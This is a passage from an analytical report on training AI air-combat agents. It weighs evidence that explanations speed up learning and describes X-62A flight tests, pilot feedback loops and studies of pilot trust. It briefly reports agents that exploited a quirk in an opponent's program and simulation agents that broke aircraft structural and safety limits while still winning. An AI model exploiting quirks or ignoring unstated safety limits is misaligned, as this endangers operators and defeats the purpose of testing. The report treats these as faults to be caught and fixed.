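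Leaving out the earlier rounds is defensible because developers can reuse an improved reward for many later agents, which spreads out the work of improving it. But the saving then depends on whether the reward still works for a new aircraft or opponent, which needs a separate test.

### An unnamed opponent

Neither iHLS nor the abstract identifies the opponent, which can greatly affect the win rate. In "Dive and Chase", switching off one rule in the opponent's program cut the agent's win rate from about 86% to just over half.

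In a Chinese paper on agents trained against many opponents, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested their agent against 12 of the 16 best teams from a national air combat competition. These teams used different styles and recent methods, and the agent won more than 70% of its fights. That result is better evidence of general skill than a near-perfect record against one weak or predictable program would be.

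Feng and colleagues also started from an adjustable strategy based on expert knowledge, which they used to generate training data and set the agent's initial policy. If one agent starts this way and another starts from random behavior, their total training rounds aren't comparable either.

The Brazilian researchers warn that an opponent that never adapts can lead an agent to overfit to predictable behavior. Explanations might make this worse. If developers study an agent's critical moments against one opponent and tune the reward to them, the agent may specialize in beating that opponent. Its win rate would rise faster, but it could be no better prepared for other opponents.

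### Why rounds in different simulators can't be compared

The Xi'an figures are most meaningful if both agents flew in the same simulator, against the same opponent, from the same starting positions. They probably did, since Yang and colleagues refer to a comparative analysis in simulation. The 20,000 rounds aren't comparable with another team's total, because rounds can differ greatly in how much experience they contain.

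The table assumes that every round lasts five minutes and uses four agents from earlier sections.

| Agent | How often it decides | Decisions in 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 50 times a second | 300 million |
| Heron Systems | 10 times a second | 60 million |
| Han and colleagues | Once a second | 6 million |
| Brazilian researchers | About every 5 seconds | 1.2 million |

Counting decisions instead of rounds would not make the two agents' training comparable. Two decisions a fiftieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the Lockheed Martin agent doesn't learn 250 times as much per round as the Brazilian one. The Lockheed Martin agent also sets the stick and throttle, while the Brazilian agent picks a heading and a speed at a constant altitude, and ordinary software flies the aircraft. The Brazilian agent should need fewer rounds because it doesn't have to learn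 to stay in the air.

The starting positions matter too. The Brazilian fights begin head-on, 20 to 60 nautical miles apart, and end as soon as one aircraft is eliminated. A dogfight that begins within gun range reaches the decisive moments much sooner.

Researchers could avoid these differences by training all the agents in one simulator, but they can't always get access to the simulators they need. The Brazilian team couldn't directly compare its agents with earlier ones for fights beyond visual range, because most of the earlier agents run in closed simulators. As a result, reporters work with totals that look comparable but aren't, as in Chen's earlier comparison of the Sichuan and Heron agents.

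Even if the gain is real, its size could change in a more realistic simulator. The Xi'an technology is limited to ground simulators, and the team plans to move to more realistic settings, iHLS reports. A simplified simulator can make a task quicker to learn and leave more quirks for an agent to exploit. Explanations may also work better there, because a network can infer intentions from a flight path more easily with perfect data than with noisy sensor data.

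### Luck in the test fights

A win rate is an estimate from a limited number of fights. Suppose each Xi'an agent flew 100 test fights, winning 90 and 99 of them. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed win rate, *n* is the number of fights, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 82.6% to 94.5% for 90 wins and from 94.6% to 99.8% for 99 wins, so the two barely avoid overlapping. If the agents were equally good, luck would produce a gap this large only about one time in a hundred. With 100 test fights each, luck in the fights would therefore be a poor explanation for the difference.

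Winning 18 of 20 fights and winning all 20 would give similar percentages, and the difference would prove very little. Reports should therefore give the number of test fights beside any win rate.

### Luck in training

The intervals show how much the results might vary if the same two agents flew more fights, but not if the researchers trained two new agents in the same way. Training starts from random network weights and includes random exploration, so two runs of the same method can produce agents of quite different strength.

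Researchers can't assume that results vary little between training runs, so they have to measure the variation. In the Brazilian work on copying a pilot's maneuvers, the simplest network was trained five times on the same mixture of real and artificial flights. It explained on average 40% of the variation in the pilot's inputs, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, so a single run could easily have come out at 20% or 60%. The results of the more advanced networks, which processed several moments at a time, hardly varied on the same mixture.

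If the true win rates of separately trained agents have a standard deviation of τ, the typical error in a method's average win rate is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\left(\tau^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)}$$

where *k* is the number of agents trained, *n* is the number of test fights per agent and *p* is the average win rate. The table uses *p* = 90% and assumes that τ is 5 percentage points.

| Agents trained | Test fights per agent | Typical error |
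|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.8 points |
| 1 | 500 | 5.2 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 100 | 2.6 points |

Running 10,000 test fights instead of 100 barely improves the estimate if they all involve the same agent. Spreading 500 fights over five agents instead of one cuts the error roughly in half. With only one agent per method, the gap between 90% and 99% could come largely from one training run happening to go better than the other.

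Selection can widen the gap further. If developers train five equally good agents and report only the best, its win rate will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the true average. With a standard deviation τ of 5 points, this adds nearly 6 points even though the agent is no better than the others. A team that keeps revising one agent's reward but trains the other agent only once could inflate the first agent's result this way without intending to.

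### Why the claim may still be right

These problems don't show that the Xi'an result is wrong. The abstract is a summary, and the full paper may report repeated runs, named opponents and a carefully matched comparison.

The proposed mechanism is also plausible. When a black-box agent loses, its developers must guess which part of the reward to change. Importance scores narrow the search to a few moments, and an estimated intention suggests what the agent was trying to do. Intentions are easier to use to adjust the reward than most explanations, because a developer who learns that the agent was attacking when it should have been protecting its position knows roughly which terms to change.

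Controlled experiments elsewhere support parts of this idea. RICE and EXPAND both did better with explanations than without on some tasks, and EXPAND cut the practice needed in two games by 35%. A drop from 50,000 rounds to 20,000 would be a 60% cut, which is larger but not implausible, particularly if the original reward was poor.

These experiments make it more plausible that explanations helped in the Xi'an study, but they can't replace the comparison missing from it. Their results also varied a lot with the task and with how the training program used the explanation.

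### An experiment that would settle it

Four groups of agents would separate the effect of explanations from the effect of pilots' advice. All of them would start with the same reward, simulator and practice opponents:

- **Neither:** ordinary training continues.
- **Pilot feedback only:** pilots watch replays and request changes to training, without seeing explanations.
- **Explanation only:** a program changes training according to a fixed rule, such as adding practice at important moments.
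- **Both:** pilots see the explanations before they request changes.

The developers would carry out the pilots' requests in the same way in both groups, ideally without knowing which group a request came from. Here is a possible outcome, with invented win rates against new opponents:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No pilot feedback | 60% | 66% |
| Pilot feedback | 68% | 80% |

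In this example, explanations add 6 points without pilots and 12 points with them. The extra 6 points are the evidence that pilots and explanations work better together than their separate effects would predict. If the bottom-right figure were 74%, pilots and explanations would both help, but pilots would gain nothing extra from understanding the agent. If it were 68%, pilots would do just as well with an ordinary replay.

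Every group should fly the same total number of rounds, counting those used to train the explanation software and any discarded agents. The researchers should publish win rates from throughout training, so that readers can compare how fast each group learned and how well it performed at the end.

Both groups of pilots should also get the same amount of time. If pilots spend four hours with explanations and two with replays alone, the extra time, rather than the explanations, might account for the better agent. The researchers should record how much of that time pilots spend learning to read the explanations. Each pilot should be randomly assigned to only one group, because a pilot who has seen the explanations can't forget what they revealed about the agent.

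The final test should use opponents that neither the developers nor the pilots have seen. These opponents should also be strong enough to win a fair share of fights, because if both agents being compared win 99% of their fights, there is no room to measure an improvement. Some should be people, who can adapt mid-fight as Banger did.

The full experiment would be large, but part of it is practical. If separately trained agents again vary by about 5 points and each flies 1,000 test fights, five agents per group should be enough to detect the 12-point gap between pilots with and without explanations. Detecting the 6-point difference between the two effects would take about 24 agents per group, or 96 in total. Half of those need pilots, which means 480 pilot hours at ten hours of review per agent. Differences between pilots would increase these numbers. A sensible team would start with the two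 pilot groups and add the others only if explanations made a clear difference.

Much of the equipment exists. Selmonaj and Schneider (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, connect trained agents to VR-Forces, a widely used defense simulator, so that people can fight them in real time. Pilots can also use the Brazilian simulator to fly in the scenarios that researchers use for its agents. The team behind it has released AsaGym, a library that connects the simulator to standard training software.

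### The closest later studies

Later dogfight studies include parts of this experiment. *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) explains an agent's choices with a colored grid that compares each chosen action with the alternatives. Each square shows the average reward, over 1,000 rounds, if the agent had taken a given alternative instead. When the agent chose to shoot, shooting earned more than any other action would have.

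A developer could use such a grid to find and correct choices where an alternative would have earned more reward. The paper treats the lower average reward for slowing down as a sign that it is a less favorable action, but the agent may slow down mostly when it is already in trouble. To judge the action itself, a developer would need to compare it with other actions in the same situations.

In the Brazilian study, fighter pilots reviewed recorded fights to judge the finished agents. Their advice could then have been used to correct the agents, but the study does not compare agents retrained with and without it.

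The most informative follow-up comes from Xi'an itself. Xiong and colleagues, whose team includes Yang and Zhang, aimed to help pilots understand the drones they fly with, and report that their agent kept its original performance. They do not claim in the abstract that it learned faster or won more often. This is weak evidence against the earlier figures, because the new study had a different goal, but a team with a dependable way to train agents in less than half the rounds would have had good reason to use it again.

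## What happened when AI flew real jets with pilots aboard

When news of the Xi'an result appeared, the team's agents had flown only in ground simulators. American agents, including those in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program, had been flying a real fighter since December 2022. ACE, which began in 2019 and ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, used dogfighting as a hard test of whether pilots could trust an AI agent to fly.

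The aircraft was the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School operates at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft, and safety pilots on board can switch off the AI agent. DARPA had planned to test the AI on smaller aircraft first. Going straight to a full-size jet saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

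### New rules for real aircraft

The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 AI flights between December 1 and 16, 2022. Some tested ACE's dogfighting agents, and others tested the laboratory's own agents for fights beyond visual range. The opponents existed only in software. DARPA reported no major problems, but the agents' results differed somewhat from those in simulation.

ACE's program manager, Ryan Hefron, told reporters that the agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but that nothing in the rules had stopped them from overstressing the aircraft (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*). Developers added structural limits before the live dogfights. *Autonomy for the World*, a case study by Shield AI, one of the companies that built agents, lists two more limits: staying above 10,000 feet and staying at least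 1,000 feet from other aircraft. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, an agent could break both and still win.

### Fights against a crewed F-16

In September 2023, the X-62A flew for two weeks against an F-16 with a human pilot. The AI agents started with defensive maneuvers, then attacked, and eventually flew at their opponent nose to nose. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they would have covered that distance in just over a second. A safety pilot who waited to see whether the agent would turn away would have had almost no time to react, which is a good reason to build up to nose-to-nose passes slowly.

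Defense News (2024) reports that the two pilots on board switched between agents to compare them and never had to take over. It counts 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, although Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the dogfights. This safety record is good but short. Even if one flight in eight needed a takeover on average, there would still be about a 6% chance of 21 flights in a row without one. The software also changed between flights, so the record doesn't apply to any single agent.

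Officials wouldn't say who won, and Hefron cited classification. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, May 2024) reported that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots, but gave no numbers. Before letting an agent fly, Shield AI expected it to win more than 90% of the fights it began on the attack and to die in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive, but these were standards, not results from real flights. There is therefore no public win rate from real flights to compare with the figures from Xi'an.

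On May 2, 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the front seat of the X-62A for about an hour. Copp watched the flight, in which the jet pulled five times the force of gravity and came within 1,000 feet of a crewed F-16. Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

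### From debrief to next flight

Between flights, pilots and engineers went through a feedback loop that Shield AI calls "fly-fix-fly". Put together from the published accounts, it has five steps:

1. **Flight.** The aircraft collects performance data while the pilots on board watch the agent.
2. **Debrief.** Test pilots and engineers discuss whether the agent made the right decisions at the right time, how it handled unexpected moves, and whether the pilots could anticipate and understand what it did.
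3. **Correction.** The company's engineers change the agent or its training. Johns Hopkins APL coordinates these changes with those from other teams, such as new test points and flight control software.
4. **Retest.** Engineers put the flight data into the simulator and train the agent further. Before an agent's first flight, Shield AI also tests it with real aircraft hardware on the ground.
5. **Next flight.** Engineers load the new software from a laptop beside the aircraft, or sometimes after takeoff.

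The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that its team could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours. An official credited this speed to the X-62A's safety system, which lets the team try new agents safely. Engineers could also swap one agent for another in minutes.

Shield AI reports that pilots on early flights noticed the agent closing in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. Engineers built the rule into the agent's training, and the company says precision and safety improved immediately.

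Shield AI doesn't give the rule itself, but a simple version shows how one could work. Suppose the agent's closing speed, in feet per second, must never exceed its distance in feet divided by 20. At 2,500 feet the limit is 125 feet per second, half the speed of the agent in the invented dogfight. An aircraft that always closes at the limit will be at a distance of

$$d(t)=2500\,e^{-t/20}$$

after *t* seconds. It reaches 1,000 feet after about 18 seconds, by which time it is closing at only 50 feet per second, so it has plenty of time to aim and won't overshoot.

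A rule like this covers every approach at once, but it also forbids a dash at the opponent, even when that would win the fight. Shield AI doesn't compare agents trained with and without the rule, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the rule or whether it made the agent win less often.

The best-known official figure for the software work is over 100,000 lines of flight-critical code changed across the 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. This is a poor measure of how much the agents learned from pilots, because retraining a neural network can completely change its behavior without changing any code, and engineers can rewrite thousands of lines of supporting software without affecting the agent's tactics.

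### Student test pilots and missile evasion

In a 2025 project called Have Remy, students at the Test Pilot School took a larger part in training an agent, working with Lockheed Martin on one that evades missiles. The Aviationist (2026) reports that they defined the scenario, helped shape the training, tried the agent in an F-16 simulator and then flew with it in the X-62A. The flights covered more than 100 test points, which are short planned trials within a flight.

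When the agent did something unexpected in the air, engineers recreated the behavior in simulation, fixed it and tested the update within hours, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit*. Recreating the fault first is important because engineers can't use the simulator to check a fix if the fault doesn't appear there. The Aviationist notes that it is unclear whether the team repeated the whole cycle of training and flight many times or went through it once.

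A person on board can also notice things that nobody thought to measure. James Wang, a lieutenant who rode in the front seat on one of these flights, told Aerospace America that it was "extremely nauseating". An agent flying with a pilot who has a battle to manage should probably fly more gently if it can do so safely, but in an uncrewed aircraft that change would reduce performance without any benefit.

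Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes tests in April 2026 in which an agent steered the X-62A toward a real aircraft using live data from an infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights. If an agent like this turns the wrong way, the sensor data may have been wrong, or the agent may have made a bad decision with good data. Reviewers need a recording of the sensor data to tell which happened, just as an instructor needs to know what a human pilot saw.

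### Reviewing a thousand fights at once

The Air Force's VENOM program has also converted several standard F-16s so that AI agents can fly them. While engineers were still modifying the aircraft, test crews at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida were reviewing agents in simulation. In King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, Major Trent McMullen explains that the crews can run one scenario 1,000 times, study how the agent's decisions vary and send recommendations to the developers.

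Simulating many fights can reveal faults that a few flights would miss. A fault that appears in one fight in a hundred should turn up about ten times in 1,000 simulated fights, but a team that flew only 21 fights would have an 81% chance of never seeing it. Simulated fights all share the simulator's errors, though, so they can't replace flights.

Test pilots first flew the modified F-16s in June 2026, and in July an AI agent took control in the air while a pilot monitored it, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. The pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. These aircraft will next test agents for ACE's successor, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which DARPA (2026) is developing for fights beyond visual range between groups of aircraft.

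Pilots will find it harder to judge the AI from the cockpit in fights beyond visual range. In a dogfight, the pilot can see the opponent and feel the agent close in too fast, but at longer range a poor decision may look and feel normal until a missile arrives a minute later. The Air Force also wants more than 1,000 uncrewed wingmen. These will have nobody on board to notice poor decisions, so reviewers will depend on recordings and whatever explanations come with them.

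### Whether explanations played a part

Pilots appear to have judged the X-62A's agents on their behavior alone. Shield AI asked them whether they could understand the agent's decisions, but neither the company nor DARPA nor the Air Force mentions using software to explain those decisions in the debriefs. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* describes one contractor's work on how an agent might convey its state and intent to the pilot in the cockpit, perhaps with visual or audio signals.

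The pilots did explain things to the engineers, though. The rule about closing speed described both the fault and how to fix it, and it improved the agent without the agent explaining anything. The feedback loop can therefore work with only a replay, an experienced pilot and engineers who listen to the pilot.

However, closing too fast is an easy fault to see. An agent that relied on a tactic like "Dive and Chase" would seem to fly well, so pilots would have no reason to complain until it met an opponent without the safety rule. Explanations would be most useful for hidden faults like this, but ACE has published nothing on how many of them its debriefs missed.

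The closest thing to an explanation in Have Remy was a set of monitoring algorithms that assess whether an agent behaves in flight as it did in simulation. The students gave feedback on these too. Such a monitor could warn a pilot that the agent's behavior had changed, but could not explain why. It would also give no warning if the agent repeated flawed behavior from the simulator.

### How ACE measured trust

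Pilots need to check on the agent often enough to catch dangerous mistakes, but constant checking leaves them little attention for the wider battle. ACE therefore needed to measure how much pilots trusted an agent during a fight, without stopping to ask them.

The University of Iowa did this in real aircraft, two-seat L-29 training jets with sensors in the cockpit. Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, had nine pilots manage a mission while they monitored an autonomous agent in a dogfight. There were nine scenarios. The researchers used three signs of trust:

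- whether the pilot switched off the agent
- how much the pilot checked on the agent, measured by eye tracking
- how hard the pilot was working mentally

They compared these signs with traditional measures, which rely on what pilots say about their own trust. In January 2023, the Test Pilot School also held a trust event in simulators, and DARPA planned follow-up flights in the X-62A for later that year.

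Each sign can be misleading by itself. A pilot may stop checking on the agent because they trust it, or because the other task has become overwhelming. A test pilot may have doubts about an agent but leave it on because the flight is meant to show what it will do. The absence of takeovers on the X-62A is therefore weak evidence that its pilots trusted the agents.

### Too much trust or too little

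Even a perfect measure of trust wouldn't show whether the agent deserved it. Highland and colleagues leave it to future work to separate appropriate trust from overtrust and undertrust. Suppose two pilots each monitor 100 fights, and the agent makes a dangerous mistake in five of them:

| | Takeovers when the agent was dangerous | Takeovers when the agent was safe | Dangerous mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
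| Pilot A | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Pilot B | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Pilot A trusts the agent too little and interrupts 15 good fights, while Pilot B trusts it too much and misses three dangerous mistakes. Counting only takeovers would show that A took over 20 times and B twice, but not that both misjudged the agent. To fill in the rest of the table, the researchers need to know what the agent would have done without the takeover. They could find out by restarting each fight from that moment in a sufficiently accurate simulator and letting the agent continue.

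Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between the agent and their other tasks. Pilots flew real combat maneuvers while the researchers simulated an agent controlling the aircraft. With the system on, the pilots did better at their tasks, had a lower mental workload and trusted the agent more. Higher trust is good only if the agent is reliable, and a system that made Pilot B more trusting would be dangerous.

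PsyPost describes a study of fighter pilots and drone groups that found a "pull-down effect", in which one drone's errors reduce pilots' trust in the others. Lyons, one of the researchers, warns that the sample was small and that others need to repeat the study. Pilots who react this way may be trusting the other drones too little, but their reaction could be reasonable if every drone runs the same policy, because a fault in one is then probably a fault in all of them.

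Kendall's flight is a more public example of how people can trust an AI more than the evidence supports. After an hour in the X-62A, he told Copp that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, though he added that people would always oversee their use. The flight consisted of planned parts of a dogfight against a known opponent, so he could see that the agent flew well but could learn very little about whether it would pick the right target in a war.

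### Meeting agents in a simulator

Most pilots will meet a trained agent in a simulator long before they fly with one. For *Design of Simulation-Based Pilot Training Systems Using Machine Learning Agents*, Källström, Granlund and Heintz interviewed and surveyed experienced fighter pilots about what they would want from such agents. Instructors wanted to adapt the agents' behavior to their trainees without waiting for simulator engineers, but found the existing tools too difficult to use. People with the right skills may not work at the training base, so even a small change can take a long time.

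Engineers stood beside the X-62A with a laptop and could act on a pilot's remark the same day. An ordinary squadron won't have that support, so it would benefit most from tools that turn an instructor's correction directly into training, like the repair system for *Super Mario Bros.*, even if the agent never explained itself.

The pilots' complaints also show that good behavior depends on the agent's purpose. Handwritten opponents often seem scripted and predictable, which makes training dull. Yet pilots in the survey that Gorton and colleagues describe considered predictability essential for beginners. An instructor's feedback might therefore make an agent better at teaching but less likely to win, which a developer who tracked only its win rate would see as a failure.

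In Switzerland, Selmonaj, Schneider, Del Rio and Antonucci built a cockpit with a joystick for the defense simulator VR-Forces, so that people can fly with or against trained agents. Each agent has separate policies for attacking, getting behind an opponent and escaping, and a "commander" policy that chooses among them. In ten-against-ten fights, agents with a commander won 80% of the time against opponents that picked their policies at random. As with Lockheed Martin's selector, a reviewer could see what each agent was trying to do from a log of the commander's choices.

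The agents train in a different simulator because VR-Forces doesn't support training. Once they are running in VR-Forces, either simulator can calculate how their aircraft move. If VR-Forces does it, the aircraft may respond slightly differently than in training, which is a smaller version of the gap between simulation and flight. The researchers plan to collect feedback from real pilots and to train agents on recordings of people flying against them, but they haven't reported doing so yet.

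The Chinese air force has tried something similar in a simulator. In June 2021 the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, reported that Fang Guoyu, an experienced air force pilot, at first beat an AI opponent. The AI learned from experience until Fang could no longer win, according to Tate, in *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training*. The AI got its feedback from the fights, so Fang didn't need to comment on them or understand the agent.

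The story leaves out how many fights there were and what happened between them. If the agent needed anything like 20,000 rounds of practice, Fang can't have fought them all, since at five minutes each they would have taken more than 1,600 hours. The developers probably trained it further in simulation, perhaps against a copy of his tactics. If so, it may have learned mainly to beat Fang, and a few fights against a different pilot would have shown whether it had.
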